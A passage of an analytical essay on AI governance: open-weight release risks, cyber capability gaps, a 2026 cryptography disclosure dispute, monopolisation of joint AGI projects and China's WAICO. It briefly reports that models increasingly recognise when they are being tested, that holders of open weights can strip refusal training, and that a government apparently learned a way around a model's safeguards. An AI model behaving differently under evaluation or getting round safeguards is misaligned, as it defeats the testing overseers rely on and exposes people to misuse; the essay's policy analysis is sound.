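A developer who releases a model's weights can no longer control how people use them. The argument that some models are too dangerous to release has four premises: a capability open to everyone reaches the least careful or most malicious person who wants it, people can remove the safeguards on released weights, nobody can undo a release, and defences may not improve fast enough to compensate. Critics dispute each premise and also ask how much harm a release adds to what would have happened anyway.

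### The least careful user

If a million people download a model, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it for a serious attack, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. If only a thousand people have access, the chance is about 0.1%. The typical user can be harmless in both cases. Misuse resembles Barrett's weakest-link goods in that the outcome depends on the worst participant, and open release does not limit who can participate.

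The best objection is that malicious people usually lack other things they need besides a model. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points out that finding a software flaw is only one of several steps that must succeed before a cyberattack does harm. The largest models also need expensive chips, but renting them for a few hours can be cheap. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran simulated attacks in which each model could process up to 100 million tokens. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus models, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. A model that can plan and carry out many steps by itself also supplies some of the skill an amateur lacks.

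### Excludability as a safety feature

The developer of a hosted model can monitor requests, run classifiers that flag dangerous ones, ban users and withdraw the model. These measures depend on users reaching the model through the developer's computers. Once the weights are public, the main safeguard left is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and AISI notes that people who hold the weights can often reverse it easily. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's own tests of open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI.

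Excluding people from a non-rival good is normally wasteful, but not if an extra user would do harm. Suppose a model is worth 1 unit to each of 999 honest users, while one further user would do 5,000 units of damage with it. Opening it to all 1,000 produces a net loss of 4,001 units, closing it to everyone produces no gain or loss, and excluding only the attacker produces a gain of 999 units. This last option is impossible with a public good, because nobody can be excluded from one. A hosted model is not a public good because its provider can exclude users, and that same ability makes it possible to share the model safely.

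In practice the owner has to recognise the attacker, and often fails. In late 2025, attackers alleged to be a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's hosted coding tool, Claude Code, in cyberattacks, according to *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview in Transformer. Bengio said that models' ability to help hackers had grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block such use. The interview is about the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and to which 100 experts contributed. The report describes growing use of AI in real cyberattacks and a greater threat of new biological weapons.

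Hosting is therefore an imperfect safeguard, but the developer can learn from failures, close the accounts involved and improve the filters. If the same group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer might never have known. Developers who want to release weights can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. This is more promising for biology than for hacking, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skills whether the user wants to repair it or exploit it.

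### Why a release differs from other mistakes

Companies often release imperfect products and recall them when something goes wrong. A developer that cannot recall what it shares should want more evidence of safety beforehand, even when the danger is unlikely.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being harmless and a 10% chance of being dangerous. Once openly released, it produces 1 unit of benefit a month if it is harmless and 8 units of damage a month if it is dangerous. It becomes obsolete after two years. Three months of hosted testing would show whether it is dangerous. If the developer could recall the model after those three months, releasing it immediately would be worth 0.9 × 24 − 0.1 × 8 × 3, or 19.2 units. Testing first and releasing only a harmless model is worth 0.9 × 21, or 18.9 units, so immediate release is slightly better. But if the developer cannot recall the model, a dangerous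 one does damage for the full 24 months. Immediate release is then worth only 2.4 units, far less than the 18.9 from testing first.

The example assumes that testing works. The International AI Safety Report warns that testing before release is becoming harder because models increasingly recognise when people are studying them. If three months of tests would reveal little, the developer gains less by waiting, but a favourable result is also a weaker reason to release the model. Permanence also has benefits. AISI observes that open-weight models give users a dependable base that no provider can change or withdraw, which matters to a hospital or ministry that has built its systems around one.

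A stronger objection is that the capability would spread anyway. If another developer is certain to release an equivalent model in four months, only those four months count. Immediate release is then worth 0.4 units and testing first is worth 0.9, so the advantage of waiting falls from 16.5 units to 0.5. Falling costs have a similar effect over a longer period. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years.

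This objection weakens the case for unilateral restraint much more than the case for a joint rule. If five developers each release a dangerous model because the other four will, each has reasoned correctly, but together they have caused the release they thought was inevitable. An agreement among them could delay it until a sixth developer catches up.

### Added risk, and the race to repair

Even if no equivalent open model exists, an attacker can already use search engines, textbooks, criminal software and hosted models with unreliable safeguards. The risk that counts against a release is therefore its marginal risk, the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it. A model that gives instructions for something dangerous adds little risk if the same instructions are available in any library.

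Lambert applied this test to Claude Mythos, a closed Anthropic model whose hacking ability caused alarm when the company previewed it in April 2026. In an earlier essay that autumn, Lambert judged that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had since reached the same level, and that there was little public evidence of much change more than a month after its release. Lambert therefore thought an open-weight Mythos in April would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". A wave of disclosures of serious software flaws, nicknamed "Black October", followed. On 30 October Lambert largely stood by the judgement but was "nervous" about it, and doubted that "fine" had been the right word for a period of expensive, forced repairs.

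A month without reported attacks is weak evidence of safety, since attackers need time to prepare and victims often discover a break-in late. The disclosures are also ambiguous, because finding and repairing a flaw is a success for defenders. The test itself can miss cumulative risk, because each release becomes part of the existing tools against which people judge the next one. If ten successive models each raise the yearly chance of a disaster by half a percentage point, each adds little, but together they add five points.

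Defenders can use the same models. A software company can search its own code for flaws before anyone attacks it, and an organisation that cannot send confidential data to an outside provider can run an open-weight model privately. But a repair protects only the people who have installed it. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, used GLM-5.3 to turn published repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks before the repairs had reached users. They did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. In such cases attackers benefit directly from the defenders' work, and better models for everyone may favour whichever side acts faster.

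### How far open models trail on cybersecurity

Open models lag behind closed ones, which gives defenders time to prepare. Anyone with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally capable models without safeguards. The lag appears to be longer in cybersecurity than the general gap of three or four months.

Lee and Barry (2026) published their estimate for the research group Epoch AI in October, in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. They used the Cyber ECI, a counterpart to Epoch's general index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale (Epoch AI, *Epoch Capabilities Index*). They found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the closed frontier had six to seven months earlier.

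AISI reached a similar result in July by testing models directly. It gave them five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those that demand over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. The institute also used simulated networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. The networks also had no active defenders, so a model that succeeds on them might still fail to break into a well-guarded company. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

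When the frontier is moving fast, models released months apart can differ greatly in ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Two closed models had made unusually large advances in the spring, and in July AISI could not tell whether open models would repeat them. By December, open models had done so. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model, whose weights became public in November, matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. The capability available to everyone had risen, although open models still trailed closed ones by about the same number of months.

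Half a year is enough for a large software company to scan its products and issue repairs, but it is much less useful to a water utility that replaces its control systems once a decade. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned of a "limited window" for strengthening defences, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Only people with access to the closed models get this preparation time. A ministry that the models' owners will not serve, or that cannot afford their prices, has to wait until the weights are released, when attackers get them too.

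### Members, host states and leaks

Keeping weights secret protects against outsiders, such as criminals and non-member governments, but not against a project's members, who have legitimate access. A government might join a shared project to find flaws in its own networks and then search for flaws in its neighbour's, much as some states used civilian nuclear aid to pursue weapons. It might also use the shared AI against its own citizens. Bengio told Transformer that too little attention goes to politicians who could use AI to strengthen their hold on power against opponents.

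The state that hosts the computers could also order staff to copy the weights, read other members' requests, or seize the data centre in a crisis. Export controls and background checks on foreigners would not stop it. Ho and colleagues proposed a "Frontier AI Collaborative", an international partnership to widen access to advanced AI, but warned that the partnership might struggle to distribute useful systems widely because the technology is dual-use, serving both peaceful and harmful ends.

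Adding members can also make theft by outsiders easier. If one site holds the weights and has a 2% chance of a serious leak each year, ten independent sites with the same security have an 18% chance that at least one leaks, and twenty have a 33% chance. Security differs between sites, so the weakest can account for most of the risk. With nine sites at 1% and one at 10%, the combined risk is about 18%, and removing the weak site halves it.

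The risk of a leak depends on how many places and people hold the secret, which can differ from the number of members. Twenty governments that use a model through one secure data centre expose its weights far less than five governments with a copy each. Membership may also reduce the motive for theft, since a state has less reason to steal something it can already use. But if members insist on their own copies in case the host cuts them off, each extra copy is another that somebody can steal.

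### When safety research adds capability

A project that tried to avoid these dangers by sharing only safety research would face what Blomquist and colleagues call "safety-capability entanglement". Some safety work makes AI more capable, and some is possible only with very capable AI. Publishing the first kind spreads capability too, and countries without advanced models cannot do the second kind unless someone gives them access.

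Training models on people's ratings of their answers is a familiar example of the first kind. Safety researchers helped develop the method to make AI follow human wishes, and it became a standard step in producing useful chatbots. Tests of dangerous abilities can have the same double effect. A regulator can identify dangerous models using a simulated network that automatically scores how far a model gets in an attack. A developer can use the same score as a target for reinforcement learning to train a model to attack better.

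Safety work varies widely in how entangled it is with capabilities. A plan for reporting accidents reveals almost nothing about capabilities, and a regulator can announce that a model failed a test without publishing the test. The risk also depends on who receives the research. If American and Chinese laboratories already have a technique, they can exchange safety findings that depend on it without either learning much that is dangerous, whereas publishing the findings would inform everyone else. Entanglement is therefore a reason to share some safety work among a few parties instead of publishing it, which turns a potential public good into a club good. The excluded parties then go without safety knowledge they may need.

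### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide what to do with knowledge that was useful to both defenders and attackers. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. They do not affect the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

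The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. In July Anthropic had instead published other results in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described improved attacks on a proposed digital-signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. Both decisions follow the same rule of publishing attacks on systems that nobody depends on and withholding attacks on systems that many people depend on.

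Accounts differ on whether the government also tried to slow the research. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team in close contact with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported a request to pause, and said it was unclear whether all the laboratories had complied. The companies' statement announced no pause. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

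The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, argues against slowing discovery in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), but supports careful disclosure, especially when defenders need time to act. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried and failed to break it, so less research means less justified trust. And no one can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument does not depend on that interest. It is supported by the fact that two companies independently found weaknesses within months, which suggests that a third probably can too.

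VandeHei reports a fear among intelligence officials that China could steal the laboratories' work, which is an argument for a pause because China cannot steal an attack that nobody has developed. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how an adversary would get the attack. A pause in America could delay an adversary that would have to steal the work, but it would only leave defenders less informed if the adversary would discover the attack itself. Open-weight models lag by six to seven months in cyber skills, so people whom the NSA cannot ask to stop may soon have models with comparable abilities. This favours Goldwasser's side if the pause would be longer than a short delay.

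Delay is unusually valuable here because defenders already have replacement ciphers and need time to adopt them. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, thought there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, because the world was already moving to post-quantum systems. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to make this move in several years' time, but now plan to make it in the first half of 2027. That gives them nearly seven months from the date of their statement, which is about as long as the whole cyber gap. Few hospitals or ministries have comparable staff and money for the move.

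Secrecy also leaves those other organisations poorly informed. The companies' statement names no affected algorithm, so a bank cannot use it to decide which of its systems to replace first. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two laboratories and the officials they consult. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", but in a joint statement with two other federal bodies the same day, it said there was no immediate and widespread threat. People outside that small group could not judge which description was more accurate.

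## Monopolisation: how a shared project can concentrate control

Restricting access to dangerous AI gives power to whoever controls that access. If several governments pool their money, chips and researchers to build one advanced system, one of them may end up controlling it. Monopolisation means that one state, company or small group gains lasting control of a technology that its creators meant to share.

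The argument that a joint project invites monopolisation starts from the possibility that whoever directs the most advanced AI will gain an irreversible advantage. A joint project meant to prevent a race for that advantage has to stop rival projects. The project's computers and staff must be in some country, and that country's government can give them orders. The government has most to gain from seizing the project when the technology is most powerful, and by then the other members have no project of their own. The Soviet Union raised a similar objection to the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy.

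### A decisive advantage

*AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first AGI project could become a world government. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar wrote the note for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The project has to decide which values and instructions to build into its AGI. The obvious arrangement gives the governing board the final say, and with it control of the later systems that the AGI helps to build. If AGI leads quickly to superintelligence, the project could automate almost the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up.

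MacAskill and Hadshar think this likely only if progress is very fast, continues for a long time and happens mostly inside one project. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects reasons for doubt. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countries could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to erase any lead. New ideas also have to pass through procurement and production before they change the balance of power.

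The three-month gap between the best closed and open-weight models also suggests that leads are short, but how much capability a three-month lead represents depends on how fast AI is improving. If the leader's capability doubles every year, a rival three months behind has 84% of it. If it doubles every month, the same rival has 12.5%. Today's gap is therefore reassuring only as long as progress does not speed up greatly.

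The risk of monopolisation also depends on what kind of organisation is in the lead. MacAskill and Hadshar consider a private company the least likely to dominate the world, because its government can watch it and take it over by force. Other countries could restrain a single government by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. A coalition is harder to restrain from outside, since it has more military power, may include the whole chip supply chain and leaves fewer potential adversaries. So although adding members to a project strengthens its internal checks, it also makes outside restraint weaker.

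### Why a joint project might ban its rivals

A joint project would not end the race if it only added another competitor. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill therefore proposes that members stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project. Non-member countries that refused to stop would lose access to AI-related trade. A developer without close rivals could slow down for a few months while AI was improving fastest. It could also forbid especially dangerous uses and protect its model weights more easily.

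Many joint projects need no such monopoly. A project that publishes safety research, tests models or buys computing time for poor countries can work alongside private developers. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) summarises a narrower approach that MacAskill also considers, which would ban only the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to do AI research, and encourage helpful ones such as forecasting. This would leave room for more independent developers, but MacAskill is unsure that it is technically feasible. One difficulty is that a model that is good at programming and mathematics is useful to both ordinary businesses and AI laboratories.

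A ban on frontier training may also be incomplete. If China stays out and keeps training, the project still has a rival to race against, but its members have some protection because their host does not control the world's only advanced AI. A more effective ban would therefore make members more dependent on the host.

### The host's temptation

Suppose a system is worth V to whoever controls it. The host receives a share s of that value while it cooperates, and would lose C in trade, supplies and goodwill if it seized the system. A takeover benefits the host when (1 − s) × V is greater than C. If s is a half and C is 100 units, seizing a system worth 120 units would bring the host an extra 60, which is less than it would lose. If the system were worth 1,000 units, the host would have reason to seize it, because the extra value would be 500.

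As AI improves, the host may also have less to lose from a takeover. A host whose AI does most of the research no longer needs the other members' engineers, so losing them matters less. But the other members might respond with cyberattacks or strikes on data centres, which MacAskill lists among the threats that countries could make against an American project that excluded them. Such threats are most credible before the host has a decisive advantage, so members would have to notice a takeover early.

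Members could avoid relying on one host by spreading the data centres across several countries. MacAskill would put half of them in the United States, partly to win American support and partly because electricity is generally cheaper there. He also proposes shutdown switches and divided custody of the model weights in case the United States takes full control after the project has created AGI.

The harm a takeover would do to other members depends on what they gave up to join. MacAskill expects that without a joint project the United States would probably dominate AI anyway. In that case, a US takeover would leave the other members roughly where they would have been, minus the money, researchers and chips they contributed. That loss may be small for a small country with no AI industry, but a country that closed a serious national programme could have lost its only chance of independence.

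### Four routes to control

A member could gain control by owning the scarce inputs, using the legal ban on rivals, having physical custody of the data centres and weights, or deciding what counts as safe or beneficial. It could do this without military force, and parts of the takeover may be lawful.

Ownership of chips, money and electricity can give one member more power than the others before anyone drafts a treaty. MacAskill writes that, on current trends, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, which few countries could afford alone. The joint project would train on a scale perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and might obtain a guarantee that sufficiently advanced chips go only to it. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany have leverage because they are essential to the chip supply chain. But they can withhold only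 future deliveries, since chips already in a data centre keep working.

A legal ban on rivals becomes more binding with time. A member that leaves the project in the first month can rehire the team it disbanded, but after five years those engineers have other jobs and their methods are out of date. Open-weight models from before the ban would still be available, but a country that relied on them would fall further behind every year.

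The country that houses the model weights can act without the other members' consent. Even if a treaty gives all members equal rights to the weights, the host's police can reach the building first. The engineers also live under the host's laws and may need its security clearances. Strong protection against theft makes custody more valuable, because it ensures that no copies exist elsewhere. Securing the weights against misuse therefore makes the project easier to monopolise, unless the members jointly control access to them.

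Abuse of the power to decide what counts as safe or beneficial is the hardest to notice, because it looks like the project's normal work. A member could call a model unsafe to delay a product that threatened its industry, or write instructions that make a model favour its interests in answers nobody thinks to check. The definition of AGI can also affect who stays in charge. MacAskill's draft treaty is temporary, and members must agree on permanent arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. If necessary, an expert committee decides when AGI has arrived. A country that dominated the committee could prolong an arrangement that suited it by having the committee repeatedly find that AI systems fell slightly short of AGI.

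### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it.

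The department had used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. It explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It replied that the technique revealed only abilities that other public models already had, though it had a commercial interest in that judgement. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in law. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the order had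 more to do with the administration's long feud with Anthropic than with fear of the model.

The government also influenced the terms on which the models returned. DW reported that a small group of American cybersecurity firms regained access to Mythos a week before the general release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026). AI researchers usually use that word to mean making a model pursue the goals its designers intend. Members of a joint project would have to agree on whose interests the model should be aligned with, and a host that could block releases could insist on its own choice.

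OpenAI was affected as well as Anthropic. On 26 June it limited its new GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and by 8 July it had permission for a broad launch. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* come from think tanks with different politics, but both describe a licensing system in practice, although the president's executive order of 2 June had disclaimed one. Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but worries that a president with sole control over releases could secretly give one party early access to a model before an election, or hold back a company that competes with one the president's family had invested in.

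Allies cannot easily plan around such a system. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes an administration that prefers to govern through broad executive discretion. By October the government had still not published its framework for frontier models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed, among other unknowns, whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

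The June order is strong evidence that a host state can cut off foreigners within hours and without warning, but weaker evidence of how a host would treat partners in a joint project. Anthropic's foreign customers had no treaty with the United States, and breaking a treaty would have harmed the United States more than angering those customers did. The government also did not take the weights. But even under a treaty, a host could cite national security, and foreign engineers might lose access to their own project within hours.

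Competition limited what the government could achieve. Customers who lost Fable could use another company's model, and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the restrictions could hand foreign sales to Chinese rivals. Washington therefore has a commercial reason not to cut off foreigners too often. If a joint project banned its rivals, its host would no longer have that reason.

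### MacAskill's comparison of project types

A project can concentrate control and still be better than the alternatives. MacAskill compares an international project, led by democracies including the United States, with a US government project, regulated private firms and a UN-led project.

| Compared with | Advantages of the international project | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| A US government project | Limits any one country's power; more legitimate; more likely to share benefits formally; possibly a larger lead over competitors | More bureaucracy, which could cause delays or dangerous mistakes; more parties who could leak secrets |
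| Regulated private firms | More likely to create a monopoly that ends racing; possibly better security | Could lead to concentration and abuse of power; less innovation |
| A UN-led project | More feasible; fewer concessions to authoritarian states; less exposed to Security Council deadlock | Weaker claim to legitimacy; China is more likely to stay outside, so a race or a conflict could follow |

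MacAskill tentatively prefers the international project, but acknowledges that centralising development could lead to abuse of power. The plan, modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat, offers the United States "a monopoly on the development of AGI which it largely controls". The other members would have real influence over only a few major decisions, since MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept much more.

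The reply to the worry about abuse is that a coalition restrains its strongest member more than having no coalition would. MacAskill expects each country to demand safeguards because it fears domination by the others. Few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so a decision that requires several leaders' consent is safer than one that a single leader can make. Suppose each of nine leaders independently has a 10% chance of wanting to become a dictator. If one of them runs the project alone, there is a 10% chance that a would-be dictator controls it. If decisions require the consent of any five, the chance that at least five are would-be dictators is about 0.1%.

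That calculation assumes equal votes. Under MacAskill's plan the United States would have a majority of the votes, so an American leader could make most decisions alone, and the danger for those decisions remains 10%. Other countries would be protected by the need for their consent only on major questions, such as the model's basic aims or the release of its weights. The calculation also assumes that leaders are independent of one another, but the same economic crisis or political movement can bring similar people to power in several countries.

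The coalition's members would still be a better check than any a US government project would have, provided they can enforce their rights. A national project would need to create its own checks. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers what would happen if Washington took direct control of AGI development and identifies seven features that could reduce the risks. Governments outside the project would depend on American institutions to maintain these features.

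MacAskill argues against a UN-led project partly on grounds of feasibility, since the United States would have to give up a lot of power. MacAskill and Hadshar add that moving from one ruler to a coalition representing 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, whereas including the whole world adds only about another factor of ten. But that last factor of ten covers most of the world's people. If the coalition represents 800 million of 8 billion people, the other 7.2 billion have no vote on a technology that could govern their lives. The project would need a better claim to authority over them than being less bad than a dictatorship.

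The hardest comparison is between a joint project and regulated private firms. Coalition partners restrain their strongest member, but competition also restrains private firms, and a joint project would remove that competition. MacAskill names concentration of power as one of the main reasons to hesitate before preferring a joint project to well-regulated private development.

### The concentration that already exists

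Power is already unevenly spread under private AI development. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) argues that AI is moving economic and political power from governments to companies. By 2022, industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. In 2021, the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic AI research, about as much as Google spent on its DeepMind laboratory alone.

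Chesterman compares today's technology companies to the East India Company, which controlled half of global trade in the early nineteenth century and had its own army. Today's companies lack that economic and military power, but Chesterman thinks their cultural and political influence worldwide is arguably greater. The figures show that industry dominates AI research, but not that one company dominates industry. Still, a joint project that gave several governments some control could spread power more widely than private development does, even if the United States remained in charge day to day.

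Many AI specialists also consider concentrated power one of the gravest risks of the present course. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Over three rounds, the experts assessed 24 risks for the following five years, mostly rating only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

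Power centralisation had an average severity of 3.47 out of 5, just behind three risks that scored 3.49. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from it at 18% (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%) if governments and organisations continued as they were. When asked separately for their three greatest concerns, 23.5% of them included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks were chosen more often, at 26.8%.

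The experts' estimate for power centralisation fell from 18% to 11% when they assumed pragmatic, cost-effective measures against AI risks. The estimate for competition between developers fell further, from about 17% to 7%. One participant wrote that "the same entities developing AI are often best positioned to capture its benefits", which makes power centralisation hard to solve by technical means. The difference between the two reductions is only suggestive, because the experts may have imagined different measures and the groups who rated the two risks were not identical.

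The 18% figure covers more than the chance that somebody uses AI to become a dictator, because the category also included unfair distribution of benefits and rising inequality. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm such as lasting authoritarian rule. Saeri and colleagues caution that the participants were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accuracy. Such specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than the best forecasters do, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer. Participants disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, and about 79% of them came from Europe or North America.

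The participants also did not compare private development with a joint project. They rated a world in which companies build most AI, and their ratings support the claim that the alternative to a joint project is dangerous too. MacAskill and Hadshar expect that if a private company came close to AGI, its government would step in, so the alternative might become a national project set up in haste and without foreign partners.

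A joint project would leave fewer organisations building the most advanced AI than private development does, ideally only one, but it could give more governments a formal say. American developers answer mainly to one government, whereas MacAskill's plan has nine founding members. The joint project would help if the main danger is a company that grows too powerful for any government to control. If the main danger is instead the host government, the project would help only if its partners could stop that government from acting alone. Otherwise it would remove the competing companies and leave the host with more power than before.

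## How governments and companies use the language of public goods

Governments and companies gain from seeming generous when they want others to join their AI plans, buy their systems or accept their rules, so they have a reason to talk about public goods whether or not they provide any. Although their motives cannot be observed directly, anyone can compare what they promise with what they give away, to whom and on what terms.

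### What China offers

The Chinese government's action plan of July 2025 described AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind" (Xinhua, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). This description covers all of AI, including chips and hosted models, which are not public goods. President Xi Jinping (2026) made a narrower claim a year later in the keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He said that China was "always committed to providing international public goods relating to AI", which requires only that China supply some AI-related public goods.

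Xi's examples were mostly diplomatic: a UN resolution on helping countries build AI skills and infrastructure, several Chinese plans, and a new international organisation. He also promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, cooperation centres with six regional groups, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries.

A place on a training course is rival and excludable. If the 5,000 places over five years were shared equally among about 130 developing countries, each country would get fewer than eight a year. The weather-warning system is closer to a public good, because a storm warning can protect everyone in the storm's path, but China chooses which countries receive the system.

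China's largest real contribution to public goods in AI is its companies' open-weight models. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) cites nearly one billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models. Because one user can download many times, the number of people who benefit is much smaller, though still large. Chatham House argues that China's attempts to lead on AI governance would gain little support without such models.

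The Chinese state has not promised that the releases will continue. Chatham House also cites a Financial Times report that government agencies had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download the companies' model weights. Moonshot, which the report did not name, went on to release Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. A ban on foreign downloads would leave existing copies in use, but foreigners would get later models only as a hosted service, if at all.

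### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a new organisation based in Shanghai. When China proposed it in 2025, the government called it an "important international public good", according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement...* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, although WAICO operates outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

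Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 founding members.

The international lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras (2026) has gone through the agreement article by article. The agreement covers only civilian AI, and its stated purposes include wider access to AI, cooperation on risks and an open-source ecosystem. Any state may apply to join, and members can leave on a year's notice. A Council of the members makes decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can also admit observers, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

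The Council must first seek consensus. If that fails, a decision needs two thirds of the members present and voting, so China would have no veto. Two thirds of all members must also attend. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and if only 26 came and all voted, 18 could decide.

Members will pay annual dues on a scale taken from the Universal Postal Union, with possible allowances for poorer countries. The Council may also accept money from companies, individuals and other governments if doing so does not distort the organisation's aims. Formal equality among members may matter less than who pays. If China covers most of the budget, other members could outvote it but would think hard before doing so.

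The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. China was the first to ratify, when the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (2026) approved it on 6 November. Three days later the foreign ministry still spoke of bringing the organisation into operation, as Cao and Sun (2026) reported for Xinhua in *Foreign Ministry: More Countries Are Welcome to Join*. Magliveras warns that WAICO could begin as little more than a bilateral arrangement. In a three-member Council, China and one partner would form a quorum and could set the procedural and budget rules before the other 35 signatories had a vote.

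WAICO looks better suited to spreading AI than to restraining it. Xinhua's *The World AI Cooperation Organization Will Focus on Three Areas of Work* (Sun and Zhou, 2026) lists its priorities as training and access, matching suppliers with users, and support for the UN. It adds that joining will not unnecessarily constrain a country's AI development. In Barrett's terms, this is coordination without mutual restraint, which is easier to agree on but does little to slow a race. Matching suppliers with users could also bring Chinese companies many new customers.

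### Representation and dependence

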